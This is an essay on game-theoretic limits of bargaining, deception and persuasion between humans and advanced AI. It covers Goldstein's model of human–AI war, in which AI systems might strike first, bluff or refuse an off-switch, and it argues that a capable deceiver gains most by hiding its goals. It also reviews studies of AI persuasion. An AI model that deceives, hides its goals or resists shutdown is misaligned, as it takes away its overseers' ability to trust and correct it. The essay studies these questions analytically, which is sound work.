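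If the owner knew as little as the buyer, they could trade at $60, for an average gain of $10 to her and $15 to the buyer. Because she knows more, they don't trade, and she loses that $10 gain. She can't fix this by telling the buyer that the exploration went well, because the owner of a worthless company would say the same. Ausubel and colleagues show that if the company is worth less than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner, no voluntary procedure, however clever, produces any trade.

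Real buyers often don't see the trap. More than 90 percent of the subjects made an offer, mostly between $50 and $75, even when they were playing for money. In another experiment, only five of 69 business students learned to bid $1 or less over 20 rounds, though they saw the result of each round. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found a related mistake in language models. In some of its auctions, the object had the same unknown value to every bidder. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the value most, and the winning models lost money on average.

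An informed seller can profit from a buyer who reasons badly, but not from one who reasons well. This is a problem for a superintelligence that wants to trade with people. If it knows far more than they do about what it is offering, careful people have reason to refuse even some offers that would benefit them.

### Why fight when fighting is costly?

War raises the same puzzle as a failed sale. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses of fighting.

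Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has an 80 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90 is better for both than war. The width of this range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war.

Many standard explanations of war leave out the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. A's expectation of gain doesn't explain why it attacks. If A now holds 50, it expects to gain 20 by fighting, but both sides would prefer that B hand over another 25. The lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other doesn't explain why they fail to settle either. Fearon finds it logically possible that some disputes are over things nobody can divide, such as a throne, but he finds this explanation less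 convincing because states can usually add other payments or take turns.

He thinks there are two better explanations. One is that a party has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A would win a war against B 80 percent of the time if B's army is weak, and 50 percent of the time if it is strong. Only B knows which it is. A weak B would accept 10, but a strong B would fight if offered less than 40.

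A could play safe by demanding 60, which B would accept either way. Or it could demand 90. A weak B would give in, but a strong B would fight, and A would end up with 50 − 10 = 40 on average. If q is the probability that B is weak, the larger demand pays when

90q + 40(1 − q) > 60,

which means whenever q is more than 0.4. A then makes the larger demand, and there is a war whenever B is strong. Nobody has reasoned badly. B would like to tell A that its army is strong, but a weak B would say so too, since that would raise its share from 10 to 40.

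The other explanation is that a party may be unable to promise restraint. Suppose the countries divide 100 now and another 100 later. If they fight now, the winner keeps everything in both periods. A has an 80 percent chance of winning now, but B is growing, so A's chance will later fall to 30 percent. Fighting still leaves each side 10 worse off.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War now, on average | 150 | 30 |
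| The most B can credibly offer A | 140 | 60 |
| A settlement both would prefer to war | 155 | 45 |

B can give A the whole 100 now. But B will later be able to get 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so it won't leave A more than 40 then, whatever it promises today. A therefore attacks, although both would do better if B could commit to leaving A 55 later. This happens even though both sides know all the facts and predict each other perfectly.

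Fearon stresses that growth alone doesn't cause a war like this. If B could make a binding promise, it could grow by any amount without provoking one. The size of the change also matters. If A's chance were going to fall only to 50 percent, B could credibly leave A up to 60 later, for a total of 160, and A would have no reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states racing to build a superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of the two.

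### Humans against AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems would be especially bad between humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and whose power is roughly comparable.

One reason is that it would be hard to judge who would win a war between humans and AI systems. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. There have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and weapons that work against people, such as germs, may do nothing to a machine. Developers also don't write an AI system's strategies by hand, and can't easily identify them after training.

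Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems may estimate the odds differently even if the odds are equally hard for both to estimate. They may interpret evidence very differently, and many people might assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools and put their own chance of victory at 100 percent. Both sides would also have reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody has a good idea of the truth. Bluffing seems the strongest of these reasons, because more intelligence on one side doesn't solve it. Even if an AI system could calculate the odds correctly, people would have little reason to believe the figure it gave them.

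The more a war would cost, the more disagreement it takes to start one. In the example with costs of 10 each, a settlement becomes impossible only if both sides are overoptimistic and their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than 20 points. If the war would cost each side 40, their estimates would have to differ by more than 80 points. Two sides that both expected a war to be ruinous could therefore avoid it even if they disagreed badly about who would win.

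The problem of growing power can arise without any disagreement. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep improving as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps very fast once AI systems improve one another. Humans would then be in A's position, with a reason to act before it was too late, and the AI systems, expecting this, might strike first. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI system would become a little stronger if humans let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. Fearon describes the same difficulty with territory, since whoever gets the high ground can use it to demand more.

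Goldstein's third concern is about how far a war would spread once it had begun. He models the choice between limited and total war with these payoffs:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Wage total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best by limiting the war, but only if each expects the other to do so. Schelling argued that people coordinate on limits by relying on obvious lines, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such lines work best when they protect both sides. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing human ones, and the AIs' data centres may be inside human cities.

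One reader of the online introduction, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubted that the range of human-level power is wide. Goldstein says that his model doesn't apply to AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills. If AI systems pass through the human range quickly, the model will apply only briefly. But such a rapid shift in power also makes an early attack tempting, so this objection weakens his argument about limiting wars more than his argument about how they start.

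Another reader doubted that humans and AI systems would each form one united side. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI system, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. That is enough for a war to be possible, but a two-party model leaves out alliances between some humans and some AI systems, which could change the odds and the possible settlements.

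An AI system that plans ahead to achieve its goals would have a reason to accept a settlement that served them better than fighting, though humans might no longer have anything to offer it. A third reader compared a dangerous AI system to a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. That would be a good objection if the system didn't respond to offers.

### What would remove the obstacles?

Based on his diagnosis, Goldstein suggests better tests of what AI systems can do, research on reading their inner workings, and war games to improve both sides' estimates. He would also limit how fast AI systems gain power. Humans might create clear lines by giving AI systems a territory of their own, possibly Antarctica. More trade would give both sides more to lose from war.

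Proof is a more direct solution to the private-information problem. If the owner of the oil company could prove what a share was worth, she and the buyer could agree on a price between that amount and one and a half times as much. Owners of the best companies would want to show their evidence. Buyers would then think less of any company whose owner stayed silent, so the owners of the next best would show theirs too, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling, and it can reveal all the private information without anyone making a commitment.

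Very intelligent parties may still fail to agree when proving their strength would also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country with a strong army and one weak point, which could be in either of two places. An enemy could gain from a surprise attack on the right place, but it would lose more by guessing wrong, so it doesn't try. Inspectors checking the army's strength would also discover where the weak point is. The country therefore refuses inspections, and if the enemy thinks the army is probably weak, the two may go to war.

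DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party uses a device that first reads the other's device. If the other device is also set to disclose and to carry out the agreed settlement, both reveal their information and keep to the deal. If not, the device reveals nothing and minimizes the other party's payoff. The country with the weak point can now safely admit inspectors, because it does so only if the enemy has bound itself not to exploit what they find.

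DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this makes every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to. Their result extends Tennenholtz's theorem about programs to cover parties with private information. Like his theorem, it also allows lopsided and wasteful equilibria, so the parties still have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

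The result assumes that nobody can disclose false information, though a party may stay silent. The devices must be able to read each other and bind the parties completely. To coordinate their choices, the parties also need a random signal that they can all see and trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet these conditions, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

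They also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program to show how ordinary programs could do this without having to match exactly. Their version usually checks whether the others would disclose and cooperate before doing so itself. Like his, it occasionally discloses and cooperates without checking, which gives cheats a small chance to exploit it.

A party that shares its code has to show that the code controls its behaviour. Sharing the code may also reveal the party's secrets before the other side has revealed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what their commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical,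 and that different parties' commitment systems may be incompatible.

Agreement depends mostly on verification. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that the parties can lie about their costs and values. If a seller can prove that her cost is $40 and a buyer can prove that his value is $60, they can trade at $50, and neither has to be clever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because verifiable disclosure adds a new move and so changes the game form. Without proof, greater intelligence only makes the parties better at choosing what to pretend. Intelligence may still matter indirectly, since someone has to design the secure box used for verification and check that it works.

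Two sides can sometimes reach a deal when only one of them proves its cost or value. If the seller proves that her cost is $40, a buyer who gets to make the final offer will offer just over $40 whenever the object is worth more than that to him. All the worthwhile sales then take place, but the buyer gets almost all the gain. An AI system that people could inspect, but that couldn't inspect them, might therefore refuse inspection without some guarantee about the terms.

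None of this solves the problem of growing power, because the two countries in that example already know everything about each other. B needs to make a promise that will still bind it after it becomes stronger. If B were an AI system, the promise would also have to bind any improved version or successor it built, and the weaker side would have to be able to confirm this in advance. If the weaker side can't, the remaining option is to slow the growth. In the example, A attacks if its chance of winning will later fall to 30 percent, but not if it will fall only to 50 percent.

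## How far can a deceiver get with a listener who expects deception?

A buyer who can't prove that an object is worth $60 to him can still say that it is. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning a message that binds nobody, can't be checked, and has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. How much a speaker can achieve with cheap talk depends partly on the listener. The usual benchmark is a Bayesian listener, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and allows for the speaker's motives. Even a superintelligent speaker can influence her only within limits.

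### Words that cost nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. Suppose an adviser knows the right amount for a client to invest, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The client wants to invest exactly that amount, but the adviser earns a commission and wants the client to invest $5,000 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount invested and the amount that person wants.

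If the client believed every figure, the adviser would add $5,000 to the truth. A client who expects this subtracts $5,000, so the adviser adds $10,000, and so on. Exact figures can't survive this reasoning, but vague statements can, because a false "high" might make the client invest far more than even the adviser wants. With a bias of $5,000, the most informative equilibrium has three messages:

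| Right amount | Message | Client invests |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $13,300 | "low" | $6,700 |
| $13,300 to $46,700 | "medium" | $30,000 |
| $46,700 to $100,000 | "high" | $73,300 |

If the right amount is $13,300, the adviser would like the client to invest $18,300. That is halfway between $6,700 and $30,000, so he has no reason to prefer "low" or "medium". If the right amount is lower, he prefers "low", and if it is slightly higher, he prefers "medium". The words are arbitrary, and Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would work as well.

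For the adviser to be indifferent at every border, each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is $20,000 here. Count the whole range as 1 and the bias as b. With N intervals, the shortest has length

(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N

and this has to be positive. So N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. A bias of $5,000 makes b equal to 1/20. Three messages then give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which isn't. If b is 1/4 or more, even two messages are too many, and the client learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Sobel and Crawford's original proof that such equilibria exist, but they confirmed the theorem and corrected the proof.

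The speaker's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula. A cleverer adviser can't get around the limit with better phrasing, because the client responds to what he has reason to say, not to how well he says it. She also invests the right amount on average, so his bias gains him no extra investment and even leaves him worse off. According to *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), the speaker's average loss equals the remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, plus b². He would therefore do better if he could commit to telling the truth.

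### Evidence from an interested party

Speakers can often offer evidence as well as claims, and choose which evidence to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely. At the start, she thinks it is 30 percent likely. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report everything he finds.

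Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. If the investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict those 30. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50 percent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

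No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions in 100 cases, because a Bayesian listener's average belief after the evidence has to equal her belief before it. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already. Here the judge ends up 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0 percent sure in the other 40, which averages to the 30 percent she started with (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30). If she convicts in a share P of cases and is at least 50 percent sure each time, her average belief is at least 0.5P. Since that average is 0.3, P can't be more than 0.6. If she insisted on being 90 percent sure, the limit would be 33 convictions. A longer argument wouldn't raise these limits, because her average belief at the end of a conversation of any length still has to equal her belief at the start.

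Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can commit himself to reporting honestly gains at least as much as he could in any other kind of communication with a Bayesian listener. The table compares four situations:

| Prosecutor's position | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check what he says | 0 | 70 |
| He can prove guilt whenever it exists | 30 | 100 |
| He designs the investigation and reports it honestly | 60 | 70 |
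| The judge believes whatever he says | 100 | 30 |

In the third row, the judge gets no more verdicts right than if she had acquitted everyone without listening, so all the benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor. A more intelligent prosecutor might come closer to designing the ideal investigation, but he still couldn't get from 60 convictions to 100 unless the judge stopped allowing for his motives.

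The limit applies to the average over the cases that the judge can't tell apart. A speaker who knows that one defendant is guilty, and can prove it, will get that conviction every time. The prosecutor also gains only because the judge's decision changes suddenly at 50 percent. If his reward rose in proportion to her belief, no evidence could help him on average.

### When silence counts against the speaker

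*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second tradition, which began with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In their models, speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. The oil company's owner would be in this position if she could prove what a share was worth. Unravelling would then force her to disclose the evidence, however skilled she was at deceiving, because buyers would treat any silence as bad news.

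The argument weakens if the seller might have nothing to show. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers think there is a 50 percent chance that the seller has no evidence of it. A seller who has evidence that the quality is below about 41 can stay silent and pass for uninformed. If the chance is only 1 percent, a seller can do this only when the quality is below about 9. So a reputation for knowing a lot is a handicap here, as it was in Chicken, and a superintelligence would find it hard to convince buyers that it has no evidence.

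Speakers may also be able to lie but face a penalty for it. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, distinguish lying, which is saying something untrue by the ordinary meaning of the words, from deceiving, which is causing a false belief. If every job reference calls the candidate outstanding, the word may be a lie, but it doesn't deceive an employer who knows the custom. A truthful "good" might deceive her, because she would take it to mean "bad". In their model, both lying and deceiving carry a penalty for the speaker. As the penalty for a given lie shrinks towards zero, his reports come close to revealing everything he knows, although full revelation is impossible when lying carries no penalty at all. But his exaggeration and the total penalty for it also grow without limit, so he would probably refuse to speak if he could.

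Rival speakers can protect a weak listener. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have the same file, any fact in it that matters will help one of them, who will then produce it. The judge only has to be able to check it. However, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that an extra speaker doesn't always help. If hiding or faking evidence costs money, a rival makes it less worthwhile, because the rival's own evidence will tend to correct the listener's impression. Each speaker then reveals more. If presenting evidence costs money, each may leave that work to the other, and the listener can end up worse off than with one speaker. Rivalry also requires opposed interests, so two AI systems that want the same thing protect the listener no better than one.

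### Testing a prover who is far more capable

Sometimes a weak listener can check a claim that she could never have worked out herself. A well-known example from computer science involves graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs match if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. You can prove that two graphs match by showing the relabelling. Proving that they don't match looks much harder, because two graphs with 50 dots each allow about 3 × 10⁶⁴ relabellings, and every one has to fail.

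In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a simple way to test a prover's claim that two graphs have different structures. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, scrambles its labels at random, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the structures differ, a sufficiently capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, and the prover has to guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million.

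A more capable prover does no better with a false claim, because the scrambled graph contains no clue to the coin toss. Randomness protects the checker just as it protects someone who chooses moves in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die. Both lose that protection if the other side can see or predict the result, so a prover who could do this with the coin would pass every round. A colour-blind person can use the same method to check that two balls have different colours. She shows a friend one ball, hides both behind her back, and swaps them or not at random. Then she shows a ball again and asks whether it is the same one.

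In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that tests like this exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle, however slowly, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A superintelligence could convince someone with an ordinary computer of the answer, though neither the person nor the computer could have found it.

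But the claim has to be exact, and the checker needs a complete description of whatever it is about. The claim that a program will produce a certain output meets these conditions. Claims that a medicine is safe, that a treaty will benefit both sides, or that the speaker has no hidden plan don't, because they depend on facts the checker doesn't have, words without an exact definition, or what someone will do later. Part of such a claim may still be checkable. A prover could show that it had correctly calculated a risk from certain data, but somebody else would have to vouch for the data.

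The test also can't make a prover reveal what it knows. If the graphs differ and the prover wants to hide this, it can give wrong answers, and the checker will remain unconvinced.

### Listeners who get the speaker wrong

The limits on cheap talk and persuasion assume that the listener understands what the speaker wants and how he chooses what to say. Suppose the prosecutor can run ten independent tests, each of which always incriminates the guilty and wrongly incriminates one innocent person in ten. He needs to show the judge only one incriminating result, and about 65 percent of innocent defendants will fail at least one test. If the judge thinks he ran just one test, she will think an incriminated defendant is 81 percent likely to be guilty. She will convict about 76 of every 100 defendants, but only 40 percent of those she convicts will be guilty.

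This exceeds the limit of 60, although every result the prosecutor shows is real. With 100 tests he could incriminate nearly everyone. A speaker who can produce more arguments has more to choose from, so ability does matter here, but only because the judge is wrong about how he selected what he shows her. If she knew how he selected it, she would acquit everyone or ask to see the other results.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an audience in which some listeners believe whatever they hear. Suppose an adviser speaks to many clients at once, wants their average investment to be $5,000 too high, and can name any figure, however large. If 10 percent of the clients are naive, he adds $50,000 to the right amount. The naive clients invest $50,000 too much and the others see through the exaggeration and invest the right amount, so the average is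 $5,000 too high, as he wanted.

In general, the adviser adds b divided by the share of clients who are naive. He gets what he wants even if few clients are naive, but the fewer there are, the more each one loses. The sophisticated clients now learn the exact truth instead of one of three vague messages. The presence of naive clients also removes a reason for the adviser to be honest. If every client were sophisticated, his bias would only make his advice less useful, and he would gain by giving up the commission. Kartik and colleagues argue that this is a reason for regulators to require banks to separate research from investment banking, since a bank that profits from naive investors may not do it voluntarily.

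Other listeners expect a lie but misjudge which kind. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) compares two military deceptions. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans believed this and defended Calais too heavily, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting. His enemy Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick, takes that road and is caught.

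In a purely hostile game like these, equilibrium messages carry no information, and the listener ignores them. If a message did help the listener, it would hurt the speaker, who would stop sending it. So a listener who ignores every message and randomizes well is safe. But people seem to start from a message's literal meaning and reason a few steps from there, as in the guessing game. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models a mixture of fully rational players and players who reason this way. In some important cases, the rational players exploit the others without being fooled. But even a rational listener can lose when rational players are rare, because a rational speaker then aims his lie at the most common kind of listener, and the few rational listeners may be caught by it too.

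Crawford also describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, modelled on stock analysts in the dot-com bubble. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message, and a receiver then picked a number. The receiver wanted to match the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to pick a number that was higher than the true one by 0, 1 or 2. In theory, messages should carry no information when this gap is 2. Senders did exaggerate, but their messages still tended to rise with the true number, and receivers relied on them more than they should have.

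A listener may also know how often the speaker lies without knowing when. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) analyses players with such coarse knowledge, and connects it to the tendency to explain behaviour by people's character instead of their situation. For example, suppose half of all speakers are honest, and the rest tell the truth 19 times and then lie the twentieth time, when the stakes are highest. After 19 true statements, a Bayesian listener still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the next statement is a lie, because both kinds of speaker have behaved identically so far. A listener who knows only that dishonest speakers lie 5 percent of the time takes the good record as evidence of honesty, and puts the chance at about 1.4 percent.

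In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested a game much like this one, with 20 rounds, one of which mattered more than the others. Receivers faced either a machine that always told the truth or a human who wanted them to get it wrong. The human senders told the truth until the key round and then lied much more often than the standard equilibrium predicts. A record of honesty in small matters can therefore be very weak evidence of honesty in large ones if the speaker knows which matters are large.

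### Does intelligence help liars or listeners more?

Some people hope that more intelligent parties will catch more of one another's bluffs. Others see no reason to expect intelligence to improve lie detection more than it improves lying.

The reason to expect a listener to catch a lie is that it has to fit everything he knows or can find out, while the truth already does. A better-informed listener has more facts to compare the story with. But a better liar also knows which facts the listener can check, and can lie only about the rest. He can also tell the truth until a lie would gain him the most.

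A step-by-step model of reasoning, like the one Crawford uses, suggests that only the difference in ability matters. With each step of reasoning, the adviser adds another $5,000 and the client subtracts another $5,000. If he reasons k steps and she reasons j, she invests (k − j) × $5,000 too much, so nothing changes when both become more sophisticated by the same amount. He can also be too far ahead. One step ahead gets him exactly what he wants, but if he is three steps ahead without knowing it, she invests $15,000 too much, which is $10,000 more than he wanted.

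If the deceiver and the listener both reason all the way to equilibrium, the deceiver no longer misleads the listener on average, but the listener also misses much of what the deceiver knows. More intelligence on both sides could therefore reduce both deception and communication.

Language models have so far been much more open than this. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models in the adviser's position and told them their bias and payoffs. The models mostly stated the truth plus their bias, which a listener can subtract. Depending on the bias, their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The more capable models could be strategically vague, but weren't until the researchers told them how many vague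 messages the equilibrium allows. With that information, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, and the others in at most 0.5 percent.

Although a superintelligence would read a person better than the person could read it, the client in the adviser example doesn't have to catch lies. She only needs to know what the adviser wants, because his bias alone determines how much she can believe. A very capable deceiver would therefore gain more from hiding its goals than from inventing better stories. The client could ask another AI system to look for lies, but then she would have to know what that system wants. These limits on deception also assume that a speaker can influence her only by giving her information, not by flattering her or wearing her down. Tests of AI persuasion measure how far real people depart from that assumption.

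### The cost of not listening

A listener who suspects deception can always ignore the speaker. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) shows that she does at least this well in any cheap-talk equilibrium, so a Bayesian listener never loses on average by listening. But it can be hard for her to know whether she would gain, because deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that is better for her than ignoring the speaker is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

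A listener can lose a lot by ignoring people whose interests largely match the listener's own. In Dean's example, a village hunt succeeds only if everyone joins in, and each villager privately knows how much effort it would take. If they stay silent, nobody hunts, but if each villager first says yes or no, they all hunt whenever everyone says yes, and nobody has a reason to lie.

With a biased adviser, the cost depends on the size of the bias. The table shows the client's typical error, which is the square root of her average squared error, if she takes his word for it, if they play the most informative equilibrium, and if she ignores him:

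| Adviser's bias | She believes him | Equilibrium | She ignores him |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $4,900 | $12,600 | $28,900 |
| $25,000 | $22,800 | $28,900 | $28,900 |
| $50,000 | $40,800 | $28,900 | $28,900 |

When the bias is small, a naive client does better than a sophisticated one, much as two honest traders did better than two calculating ones. The adviser lies to the naive client by only $5,000, but he can't tell a suspicious client anything precise. Believing him is safe only if she is right about his bias, though. If his bias were $50,000, she would do better to ignore him, and if he always wanted her to invest everything, her typical error would be about $58,000. Ignoring him guarantees a typical error of no more than $28,900, whatever he wants and however clever he is.

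These figures are for a single piece of advice. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), if the two deal with each other repeatedly and are both very patient, her typical error can be as low as about $13,000, even if his bias is enormous. Each can punish the other in later rounds for breaking their arrangement, so it works only as long as the adviser still has something to gain from her.

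## Do stronger persuaders exceed those limits with real people?

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI argues for or against a claim. Under the formal limits on persuasion, a Bayesian listener who knows this won't, on average, move toward the side the coin picked.

Real people do move closer to the position a persuader argues for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued with each person, randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

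The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen which side the model would argue, so they were like the judge who doesn't know how many tests the prosecutor ran. The formal limit still holds, but it applies only to people who account for what the speaker is trying to do.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, spanning 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A persuader's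 effect is the shift in opinion beyond the control group's.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to rely on information. They beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
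| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid preparation, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had good reason to try. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and the debaters £30, and the four best persuaders in every group except the ordinary people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament players also got a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their effect relative to the AI's. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the issues that every group argued about.

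The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

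People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. That difference was 10.8 pence in an earlier version of the paper, and the older figure still appears in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 462*.

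### The same number of words

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In one condition, the researchers therefore limited the AI to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, both by about 12 points. Their sense that it understood them fell by only about half as much, and they found it more human-like. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. This suggests that the AI won by delivering more information, not by charm or a subtle reading of the other person.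 The evidence isn't conclusive, because the restriction changed length and speed together, and a model that has to be brief may lose something besides facts.

The slowed AI's tie with these debaters is still a strong result, because a comparison across experiments suggests it would have beaten ordinary people by about 5 points.

AI persuasion is mostly a change in price rather than in kind, if a change in kind means doing something nobody could have done before at any price. No person can write 294 relevant words in a second, but a campaign could perhaps come close by putting a room full of researchers, with a library of prepared answers, behind a single chat window. The experiment didn't allow this, since it disabled copying and pasting and stopped the humans from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign could also hold as many conversations using people. A 14-minute talk with each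 of 50 million voters would take about 11.7 million hours, or roughly 5,800 people working full time for a year.

So far, AI hasn't made persuasion enormously cheaper. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI makes most of the talking nearly free, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

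The listener's reading speed also limits how much an AI can gain by making more claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points. The data follow a roughly logarithmic pattern, and if each doubling of claims adds the same amount, it adds about 2.6 points. Another 10 points would then take about 540 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or more than one every two seconds. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that a much stronger persuader would need better facts, more time, or some method other than making more claims.

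### Does a bigger model persuade better?

Earlier research tested whether larger models are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write short messages on American political issues and showed them to about 26,000 people. The average message shifted opinion by 5.8 points, about as much as one written by a human. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

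Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a clear difference. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence, so they couldn't improve on that measure. According to Bocconi University, whose researcher Paul Röttger worked on the study, the best-fitting curve implied that a further tenfold increase in size might add less than 1 point. When the study appeared in a journal in March 2025, it was a good reason to doubt that superhuman persuasion was close.

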